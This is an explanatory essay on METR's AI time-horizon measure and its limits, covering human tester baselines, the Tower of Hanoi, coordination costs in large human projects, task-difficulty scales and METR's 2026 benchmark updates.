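METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people. If one person finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after five, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues defend this by arguing that people often fail for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or interruptions. They acknowledge that leaving out failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

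In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that taking failed attempts into account raises the time horizons of AI models by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the horizons themselves. If the horizon of METR's human testers rose by the same percentages, it would go from the 98 minutes estimated below to between 2.1 and 2.4 hours.

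### The human testers' own horizon

People can have a time horizon too. METR's testers succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the shortest tasks, but in 286 of 558 (51%) at the tasks longer than a minute. (An appendix also gives 286 successes, but out of about 460 attempts, or 62%, for the 97 tasks in the middle group alone.) Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the testers' results and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected around eight hours, because they paid testers for up to eight hours per task.

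The 2026 online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates that the testers succeed half the time on tasks that take 98 minutes. On its curve, the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length, which gives a success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the rate would be about 0.1%.

The essay then extends the curve to tasks that take a month and gets a success rate of about 3%. It seems to use a calendar month of 720 hours. With METR's month of 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%. Both figures go far beyond the data. The longest measured human time in the set of METR tasks that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analysed was 18.5 hours.

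These figures probably understate what people can do, and the most important reason may be how testers were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for being faster than everyone else. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, since they could expect to earn more by moving on to another task. METR's reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. A professional whose job depended on the result would presumably try for longer.

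The testers were also new to each project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors from the same pool with the people who maintained one of METR's own programs, using real problems in its code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. On another problem, a maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor spent nearly two hours and produced work that needed changes before anyone could use it. Contractors often had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day.

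The comparison covers only four problems, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but it shows how much a task's length depends on who does it. If the ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take a maintainer one to three hours. The 22% success rate may therefore be a better measure of newcomers to a project than of people who know it well.

Better incentives and more experience would raise success rates, but it is unclear whether success would still fall as tasks got longer. The essay considers what would follow if well-motivated people succeeded on 50% or even 80% of 16-hour tasks, and in both cases it assumes that they would succeed less often on longer ones.

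### Does a competent person have an infinite horizon?

Many people think a competent professional can do a task of any length, given enough time. Kwa and colleagues mention a natural interpretation of the time horizon in which a person given x hours has a horizon of x hours, so unlimited time would give an unlimited horizon. They also argue that an AI system would have an infinite horizon at a given success rate if it could do everything human experts can at that rate.

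The 2026 essay disputes the first of these ideas, arguing that there is little reason to expect people to succeed half the time on tasks of any length, because longer tasks in METR's set may also be harder. A month-long task could consist of many straightforward pieces or of proving a difficult theorem. Most people's confidence about long tasks comes from tasks of the first kind.

A commenter on the essay asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of completing a year-long task, and whether they would still be unable to do it if they had ten years. The essay's author replied that this depends on the task. More time for checking would probably bring success on a long series of easy steps, but even ten years might not help with the theorem.

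Neither side can settle this with METR's curve, because whenever β is above zero, the formula gives a chance of success that falls towards zero as tasks get longer, and so always gives a finite horizon. If people's success levelled off at, say, 60% however long the task was, their 50% horizon would be infinite, but the formula couldn't represent that. To find out whether success levels off, researchers would need to measure people on tasks that take weeks or months, which would be very expensive.

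The data also can't show that a task is too complex for everyone, because Kwa and colleagues confirmed that each task was possible by having at least one person complete it. The 22% success rate for a single attempt at a 16-hour task is evidence of a ceiling for a typical METR tester under those conditions, but not for people in general.

Defenders of an infinite horizon seem right about tasks that are long but not otherwise hard, provided people can check their work. If the chance of an uncaught mistake were the same at every step, the chance of success would eventually fall to almost zero as tasks got longer. But people can check longer tasks more carefully, and the extra checking may take surprisingly little effort. The Tower of Hanoi illustrates this because it can be made arbitrarily long while each step stays easy.

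### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

A simple rule solves the puzzle for any number of discs. On the first move and every other move after that, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction and from the last peg back to the first. On the moves in between, they make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. They have to remember only whether they just moved the smallest disc. A child could do any single step, but at one move a second, 20 discs would take 12 days without sleep, or about seven weeks of eight-hour working days. That is longer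 than a month-long task by METR's measure of working time.

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested AI models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number grew. Giving them the method in advance hardly helped. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them, even though they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models' ability to reason had fundamental limits.

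But simple arithmetic about errors also predicts a sudden collapse. The table shows the chance of making every move correctly at two levels of accuracy per move.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would usually succeed with five discs and almost always fail with eight, even though its ability to do each step hadn't changed. This could explain why knowing the method didn't help much, though it doesn't explain why the models wrote less.

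Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote with the AI model Claude, partly as a joke. He argued that the models had to write out every move and ran into limits on the length of their answers. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, the models did well with 15 discs. He also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles, which the models had failed, had no solution. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought the Apple study was important, acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

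The river puzzle also shows that a shorter task can be harder than a longer one. In the Apple study, one model almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a version of the river puzzle that can be solved in 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training. A person who knew the rule for the discs but had never seen the river puzzle might well have the same trouble.

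Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported an error-free run of the 20-disc puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a small AI model that got about one move in 500 wrong, so a single run through all 1,048,575 moves would have contained about 2,000 mistakes. They therefore split the work into single moves. For each move, a fresh copy of the model received the current position, the previous move and the rule, and had to give only the next move. They kept asking new copies until one answer had three more votes than any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong.

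Voting works so well because the chance of a wrong result shrinks quickly as the required lead grows. If each copy is wrong 0.2% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is about 0.002 × 0.002 × 0.002, or eight in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of even one mistake is under 1%. Multiplying two million-digit numbers takes a trillion small multiplications, and a lead of five votes would keep the chance of any mistake at about 3%.

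A group of clerks could use the same method, and so could one person who did each step several times, although someone working alone is more likely to repeat a mistake. If one person gave three answers for most moves, at one answer a second, the 20-disc puzzle would take about 36 days without sleep. This suggests that length alone doesn't set a ceiling until the work takes more time than is available. For large projects, that limit depends partly on how many people can share the work.

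However, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the rule in advance. Voting also can help only when people are more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose 40% of people get a step right and the other 60% all make the same mistake. If people voted until one answer led by three votes, the result would be right only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for one person chosen at random.

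## What groups can do that no single person can

A group has more working hours than any of its members, and it can also know more than any of them could learn.

### What one life can take in

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist hits ten keys a second, but each letter adds only about one bit because English is so predictable. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores how hard the typist strikes each key.

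Typing speed might depend on the fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of perception. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and the record holder for memorising a long string of ones and zeros took in about 5.

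Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would reach about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. At one bit per letter, that is about 42,000 books of 80,000 words. People read far fewer. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) gives 7,280 books for a person who reads two a week for 70 years, though the British prime minister William Gladstone claimed to have read 22,000.

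The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories, which matter most for a ceiling on complexity. The rate also depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. Zheng and Meister list rates of up to 50 bits a second for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts people's capacity to select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. Even at 50 bits a second, the lifetime total would be only about 10 gigabytes.

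A bigger problem is that bits are a poor measure of understanding. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a few words can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. The 2 gigabytes therefore limit how much a person can read or hear, but they don't measure how complex an idea the person can grasp.

### The burden of knowledge

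*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that the way people invent things has changed because, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower area, which means they need colleagues who know the rest.

Jones found signs of both in data on inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Those in fields with more existing knowledge were also more specialised and worked in larger teams, but they were hardly any older at their first invention. In Jones's model, this is because few people would enter a field that took many more years of study for the same pay. People in fields with more knowledge therefore learn a narrower part of them instead.

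Later evidence mostly points the same way. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay that disputes the theory, acknowledges that journal authors are getting older, that Nobel laureates are doing their best work later in life, and that fewer researchers work across several fields. But these trends could have other causes. Email makes it easier to work with people far away, and an ageing workforce would produce older authors even if there were nothing more to learn.

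The economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found a way to tell these explanations apart. When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere gained access to decades of Soviet work, which was strong in some areas of mathematics and weak in others. Collaboration grew more in the areas where there was suddenly more to learn, and mathematicians in those areas also became more specialised. Email presumably spread through all areas at about the same time, so it can't easily explain the difference. This seems better evidence for Jones's theory than the long-term trends, although it comes from one science and one unusual event.

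The amount someone must learn to do new work doesn't have to grow as fast as knowledge does, and a better theory or textbook can reduce it. New ideas can replace old ones, so an astronomy student today can skip the details of Ptolemy's system.

### The enormous theorem

No single person produced the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are those that can't be broken down into smaller ones. For example, the six rotations of a hexagon aren't a simple group, because they break down into a group of two (half-turns) and a group of three (third-turns). Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions.

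The original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups has about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Ronald Solomon, who worked on the proof, calls the classification a 110-year project in *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups* (2001).

Mathematicians can share the work of a long proof because each can use a theorem without knowing how it was proved. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every simple group with an odd number of elements is of the most basic kind. Others could then rely on that one sentence and consider only groups with an even number of elements. A theorem lets mathematicians use a long argument as a single unit, roughly as a chunk lets one person remember several pieces of information as one.

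Someone also had to divide up the work. Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme of steps in 1972 and became the project's unofficial coordinator. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1978), he expected the proof to cover at least 5,000 journal pages, with perhaps 80% of them already written. The final length was about 15,000 pages.

In 1983, Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for 21 years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

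One person probably couldn't have produced the whole proof. It would have taken more than a page of new, publishable mathematics every day for 40 years, and the average contributor wrote about 150 pages in total. A determined expert could perhaps have read it all within a career, since it would take about eight years at five pages a day. At 3,000 letters a page and 10 bits a second, reading it would take less than three months of 16-hour days, but nobody could follow it at that speed. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), nobody had ever read it all.

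Mathematicians therefore had to trust one another. Remmert and Waldecker (2026), in *Big mathematics*, treat the classification as possibly the first example of industrial-scale mathematics and study the role of trust and consensus in it. Such trust depends on some people knowing the details, and many contributors were growing old. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began writing a shorter, more orderly proof in a series of books so that younger mathematicians could learn it. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume came out. The tenth appeared in 2023, and the series was still unfinished. Henke and Liebeck, in *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications*, describe a separate programme to reprove part of the classification using a newer theory.

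The other way to preserve the proof was to write it so that a computer could check every step. Fifteen people had taken six years to do this for Feit and Thompson's theorem alone. A contributor to the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), which records discussions among people who write such proofs, thought it would be "hopeless" to get humans to do the rest. AI agents directed by Axiom's staff finished it in 24 days in October 2026.

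The computer check also found mistakes. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, and uses another route. According to 虎嗅网, that argument dated from 1986, and the human proof has 34 major logical faults. The theorem itself turned out to be true, so the group got the right answer despite mistakes in the proof that its members had missed for decades.

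### The cost of adding people

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950.

Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair of people has to spend one hour a week talking. In a team of n, each person spends n − 1 hours talking and has 41 − n left, so the team does n(41 − n) hours of other work. One person does 40 hours, 10 people do 310 and 20 people do 420. After 21 people the total falls, and a team of 41 has no time left for other work.

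Large organisations limit how many people have to talk to each other by dividing them into teams. If a hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 495 pairs of people need to communicate instead of 4,950. This works if the teams' tasks are fairly separate. If one team's decisions keep affecting the others, the leaders have to pass on a great deal, and anything they don't notice won't get passed on.

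New members also take time to become useful. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". People call this Brooks's law, although he described it as an outrageous oversimplification.

Brooks's law, the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later, holds when too little work remains to make up for the time lost to training. Suppose five programmers have four weeks of work left, and their manager hires five more. For the first four weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes up half of everyone else's time. Half the work then remains, and ten people need another week to finish it, so the project takes five weeks instead of four. If there had been ten weeks of work left, the same newcomers would have shortened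 it to eight. The law is therefore a warning about adding people late, and it doesn't set a maximum size for a team that has time to prepare.

Dividing the work also creates room for mistakes between the parts. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave the force of the thrusters in pounds and another's expected newtons. Each program made sense on its own. The classification had similar problems. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the proof's many authors used different notation, definitions and unstated assumptions, and that a team checking part of it had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. A specialist who reads only one side is unlikely to notice such a mistake, and having more specialists check each side may not help.

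### How often very large projects succeed

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford who studies very large projects, has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that the projects come from more than 160 countries and range from computer systems to dams and the Olympic Games. According to Flyvbjerg and Gardner's summary for the Next Big Idea Club, nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

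These alarming figures measure how closely projects match their forecasts. A bridge that opens two years late and costs twice as much as planned has still been built. Flyvbjerg argues that promoters often underestimate costs and exaggerate benefits to get their projects approved, and a project with a dishonest budget would probably exceed it even if the work were simple. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) notes that Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway whose estimated cost has since doubled.

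Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* that solar power projects went over budget by 1% on average, and nuclear power stations by 120%. They attribute much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders get better as they go, and a mistake in one panel rarely affects the next. A nuclear power station has many different parts that have to work together. How a project's parts depend on one another therefore seems to matter more than its size.

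### A ceiling or a rising cost?

Most of this evidence shows that work takes longer, costs more money and contains more mistakes as it gets more complex. Mathematicians completed the classification, although it took longer than its leaders expected and contained mistakes. People also build nuclear power stations despite the expense. When a group fails to finish something, it is usually hard to rule out that more money, more time or a better division of the work would have been enough.

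The time people spend coordinating can still grow until it limits what a group can do. The team in which every pair has to talk can never do more than 420 hours of other work a week, however many people want to join. If a task has to be done that way, the team will fail when the task needs more work than it can do before the deadline. Knowledge can have a ceiling too, if experts retire or die faster than they can teach their successors. Either ceiling can rise when someone finds a better way to organise the work or record what people know.

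The strongest case for a lasting ceiling is that some discoveries may require one person to know several things at once. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil making blood less thick, while others described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Both findings had been known for years, but the two sets of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and apparently nobody had connected them. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial later found some benefit.

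A thousand specialities can be paired in about 500,000 ways, few enough that someone could study each pair. They can also form 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four, and the groups of four alone are about five times the number of people alive. Researchers don't have to try every combination, because they can often guess which fields are related. But if an important discovery depended on four fields that nobody had any reason to connect, a group could know everything it needed and still have little chance of making the discovery.

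## Scales of task difficulty, and tasks no human tester can finish

To locate a ceiling, we need a scale that gives each task a number, including tasks that people fail. Psychologists and management researchers have built several scales for human work. More recent scales rate people and AI systems together.

### Counting acts and cues

Wood's 1986 paper also describes a three-part score based on a task's acts and cues. Component complexity is the number of cues a person has to use, added up over all the different acts. Coordinative complexity counts the links between acts, such as one having to come before another. Dynamic complexity is how much the other two change during the work.

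Suppose someone boils an egg. They heat the water until it bubbles (one cue), lower the egg in if its shell isn't cracked (one cue), and take it out at a time that depends on the clock and the size of the egg (two cues). The component score is 4. Two of the acts each have to wait for the one before, so the coordinative score is 2, and the dynamic score is 0. If the gas runs out and the cook has to light a camping stove, that might add an act with two cues and one more link, for a dynamic score of 3. To combine the three scores into a total, someone has to decide how much each counts.

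Repeated acts don't raise the component score, so a task with a dozen eggs scores the same as a task with one. This agrees with METR's rule that a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But the Tower of Hanoi also has the same two kinds of move with five discs as with 20, although five discs take 31 moves and 20 take more than a million.

Wood's scale has no upper limit, since a task can always have one more act, and no score on it marks where people start to fail. The score also depends on how finely the work is divided, because "light the stove" could be one act or five. In *Task Complexity* (2015), Thorvald Hærem, Brian Pentland and Kent Miller argue that the usual definitions suit one person's work better than work shared among many. They propose looking at the possible paths through a task instead. A job with ten choices, each between two acts, has only 20 acts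 to count but 1,024 paths.

### Orders built on orders

The psychologist Michael Commons and colleagues rank tasks by how many layers of organisation they contain. In their Model of Hierarchical Complexity, a task belongs to a higher order if it organises two or more tasks of the order below in a non-arbitrary way. Working out 7 × (4 + 2) meets this definition because the person has to know how adding and multiplying fit together. Working out 4 + 2 and then, separately, 7 × 3 doesn't, because it makes no difference which calculation comes first.

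The orders start with simple reactions and go up through sentences and arithmetic to "formal" reasoning, such as solving an equation with one unknown. At the "systematic" order people relate several variables in one system, and at the "metasystematic" order they compare whole systems. At the higher "paradigmatic" order they fit such comparisons into a new paradigm, and at the "cross-paradigmatic" order they combine paradigms into a new field. A later version of the list has 17 orders.

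Few people seem to get near the top of the scale. In 1982, Commons, Francis Richards and Deanna Kuhn asked undergraduates and graduate students to compare the systems of relations described in four stories, and the graduate students reached the metasystematic order more often. Commons and colleagues have estimated that roughly one in five adults reach the systematic order and one or two percent reach the metasystematic order. These estimates are rough because tests of the highest orders have mostly used educated volunteers.

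The definition allows orders above 17, since someone could always organise two tasks of the highest order into a higher one. In practice, the list stops where there are no more examples. Supporters of the model illustrate the highest orders with famous scientists who created new fields, and there are too few of these scientists to test whether the orders differ in difficulty. The top of the list is therefore close to a record of the hardest things people are known to have done. Eeva Kallio (2011), in *Integrative Thinking Is the Key*, questions whether adults go through new stages above formal reasoning, and suggests that they instead get better at integrating different points of view.

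### How far ahead a job looks

Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst and management consultant, measured jobs in units of time. In the 1950s, while working with the Glacier Metal Company in London, he developed the "time span of discretion", the longest period for which someone in a job has to rely on their own judgment before a manager can tell whether the work is good enough. He later measured it by the deadline of the longest task in the job. On his scale, a machine operator might have a span of less than three months and the head of a very large corporation one of 20 to 50 years. He believed that each person also has a maximum span, which grows during adulthood.

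Jaques's main evidence was that people whose jobs had the same time span tended to name the same pay as fair, even in different trades. The sociologist Alan Fox was an early critic, in *The Time-Span of Discretion Theory* (1966). One problem is that pay and deadlines both rise with rank, so a match between them may reflect how companies are organised more than how hard the work is.

Jaques's measure also counts calendar time, whereas METR counts hours of work. A forester responsible for a stand of oaks has a time span of decades, but for most of that time the trees are just growing. A simultaneous interpreter's mistakes show within seconds, so the job has almost no time span, yet hardly anyone can do it. The top of Jaques's scale is the longest plan any organisation makes, and a plan for a simple task could be that long.

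### Putting people and AI on one scale

Item response theory, which many exam boards use, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from who answered which questions correctly. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when they are equal.

This method puts people and AI systems on one scale, since both can answer the same questions. But if every test-taker fails a question, the data show that it is very hard for them but not how hard. Two questions that nobody can answer come out as equally hard, even if a slightly better test-taker would have solved one and the other is far beyond everybody.

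Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by rating questions against written descriptions. They use 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5+", for demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. On the knowledge scales, the lowest levels cover what children learn at school, and the highest cover graduate study or beyond. An AI model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests on every scale. The researchers could then describe an AI system by the level on each scale at which its success rate drops to half.

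A question reaches level 5 because it fits a description, not because researchers measured how many people in a sample could answer it. Level 5+ covers everything beyond the last description, so a question that is hard for a doctoral student and one that no expert has been able to answer could both be rated 5+.

Researchers could instead define levels by the share of people who succeed. Suppose everyone could do a task at level 0, and each level after that had a tenth as many successful people as the one before. One person in 100,000 could do a task at level 5, so researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen people to find a few who could. With about eight billion people alive, the scale would end just below level 10, because only one person would succeed at that point. This limit would depend on the size of the population as much as on the tasks, and the scale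 couldn't rank tasks that nobody can do.

Even below the top of a scale, the steps may not be equal. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Whether AI appears to be improving at a steady or accelerating rate could therefore depend on the choice of units.

### When the tasks run out

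METR addresses the problem of units by measuring tasks in human working time. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out, this amounts to item response theory with difficulty tied to something people understand. The Lexile system for reading similarly ties a reader's ability to the difficulty of texts. The disadvantage of using working time is that people have to do the tasks first.

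Most of the tasks behind METR's original results took human contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, but none of the 228 was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

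The problem began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, and adds that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks take people. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

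METR found that the estimate depended on details that have little to do with long tasks. When a researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope gently and stay high for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. In another check, leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research problems.

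The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times from testers and used an expert's estimate. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 20 hours could therefore take 5 hours or 80. The longest tasks on the list probably include several whose length METR overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. When the researcher capped all lengths at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

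ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were all off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That error would shift every model's horizon by the same factor, so the trend wouldn't change. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the trend could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

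The estimates also make a ceiling harder to detect. METR uses them both when nobody attempted a task under timed conditions and when everyone who attempted it failed. A task that every tester failed can therefore be given a length of 20 hours, the same as one that two testers finished in 20 hours. The failures might be evidence of a limit, at least for those testers, but the length doesn't show them.

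### Is a longer task a harder one?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, tests how closely the time a task takes humans matches its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. The reanalysis let that amount vary with task length, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The new curve predicted success better than the old one on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures the researchers tried.

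The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour software task in METR's set is barely harder for AI systems than one that takes a person a few minutes. A rise in an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Outside the flat stretch, METR's assumption is close to correct.

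Tasks of the same length also differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI systems. When a system tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only length mattered. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

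Human time can be a much worse guide to AI success in other kinds of work. METR found only a weak relation between the two in tasks that involve understanding videos, and a 2026 study of a broad range of office work found the same. Nobody knows whether human time still predicts AI success in software tasks longer than 30 hours. The curve could flatten again or get steeper, and nobody could tell from METR's formula.

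All this concerns difficulty for AI. Nobody has drawn the same curve for people, partly because METR has far fewer human attempts and partly because it uses the successful ones to set the task lengths.

### METR's update of November 2026

By autumn 2026 METR needed longer tasks, despite the problems with measuring them. The update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, which is understandable given the cost of paying people to attempt such long tasks. But METR checked its earlier estimates against tasks that people had finished, and it has no completed human attempts to check most of the new estimates against.

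On the new tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do work that would take a person about a week. The length of the tasks they can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, which is slightly faster than the four-month doubling in earlier results. If task length kept growing at this rate from 40 hours, it would pass 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work, in a little over three years.

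This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows that human working time also has an upper limit. No one person can do a task that takes longer than a career, so nobody could measure its length. METR could ask how long a team would take, but team hours are a different unit, because some of them go to coordination and METR's measure requires hours of work that must be done in sequence.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which AI systems did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models are improving, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"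 at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

There are too few of these judgment tasks to work out a trend, and they are also harder to score. A program can score most of METR's software tasks, so the difficulty is finding people to do them. But researchers have to read and rate a design for a new test, and they might well mark down a model's design if it were too subtle for them to appreciate.

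METR's longer software tasks may also be easier than their length suggests, because they are more clearly defined than real work. METR rated its earlier tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task had about three of the 16 and none had more than eight. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its own employees give them than on METR's original ones. The writer Ramez Naam, whose figures Faisal reports, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task can be if models are to succeed 80% of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while METR's trend implied figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Similar AI systems can therefore fairly be described as able to do tasks that take a week or only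 a quarter of an hour, depending on the tasks and the success rate.

### Problems nobody has solved

Another way to keep a test from becoming too easy is to use problems with no known solution. Nobody then has to measure how long people take, and an AI system can't have memorised the answers. But the results are hard to grade because there is no answer key.

A computer can grade answers to some problems. One old problem is to find the largest number of equal-sized balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in ordinary space but unknown in most higher dimensions. In 2025, Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A program can check the arrangement just by calculating the distance between the balls in each of the 175,528 pairs. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026),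 the research institute Epoch AI likewise chose problems for which nobody knew the answer but a program could recognise a correct one.

*UQ* (2025), by Nie, Liu and colleagues, collects 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to history. When an AI model proposes an answer, other models check it for mistakes, and people with the right knowledge then judge the answers that pass. About 15% of the best model's answers at the time passed the first check, and only some of those turned out to be right. The human review is slow, and it works only if someone can follow the answer.

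Even the claim that a problem is unsolved can be wrong. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the answers, which is useful but very different from solving the problems.

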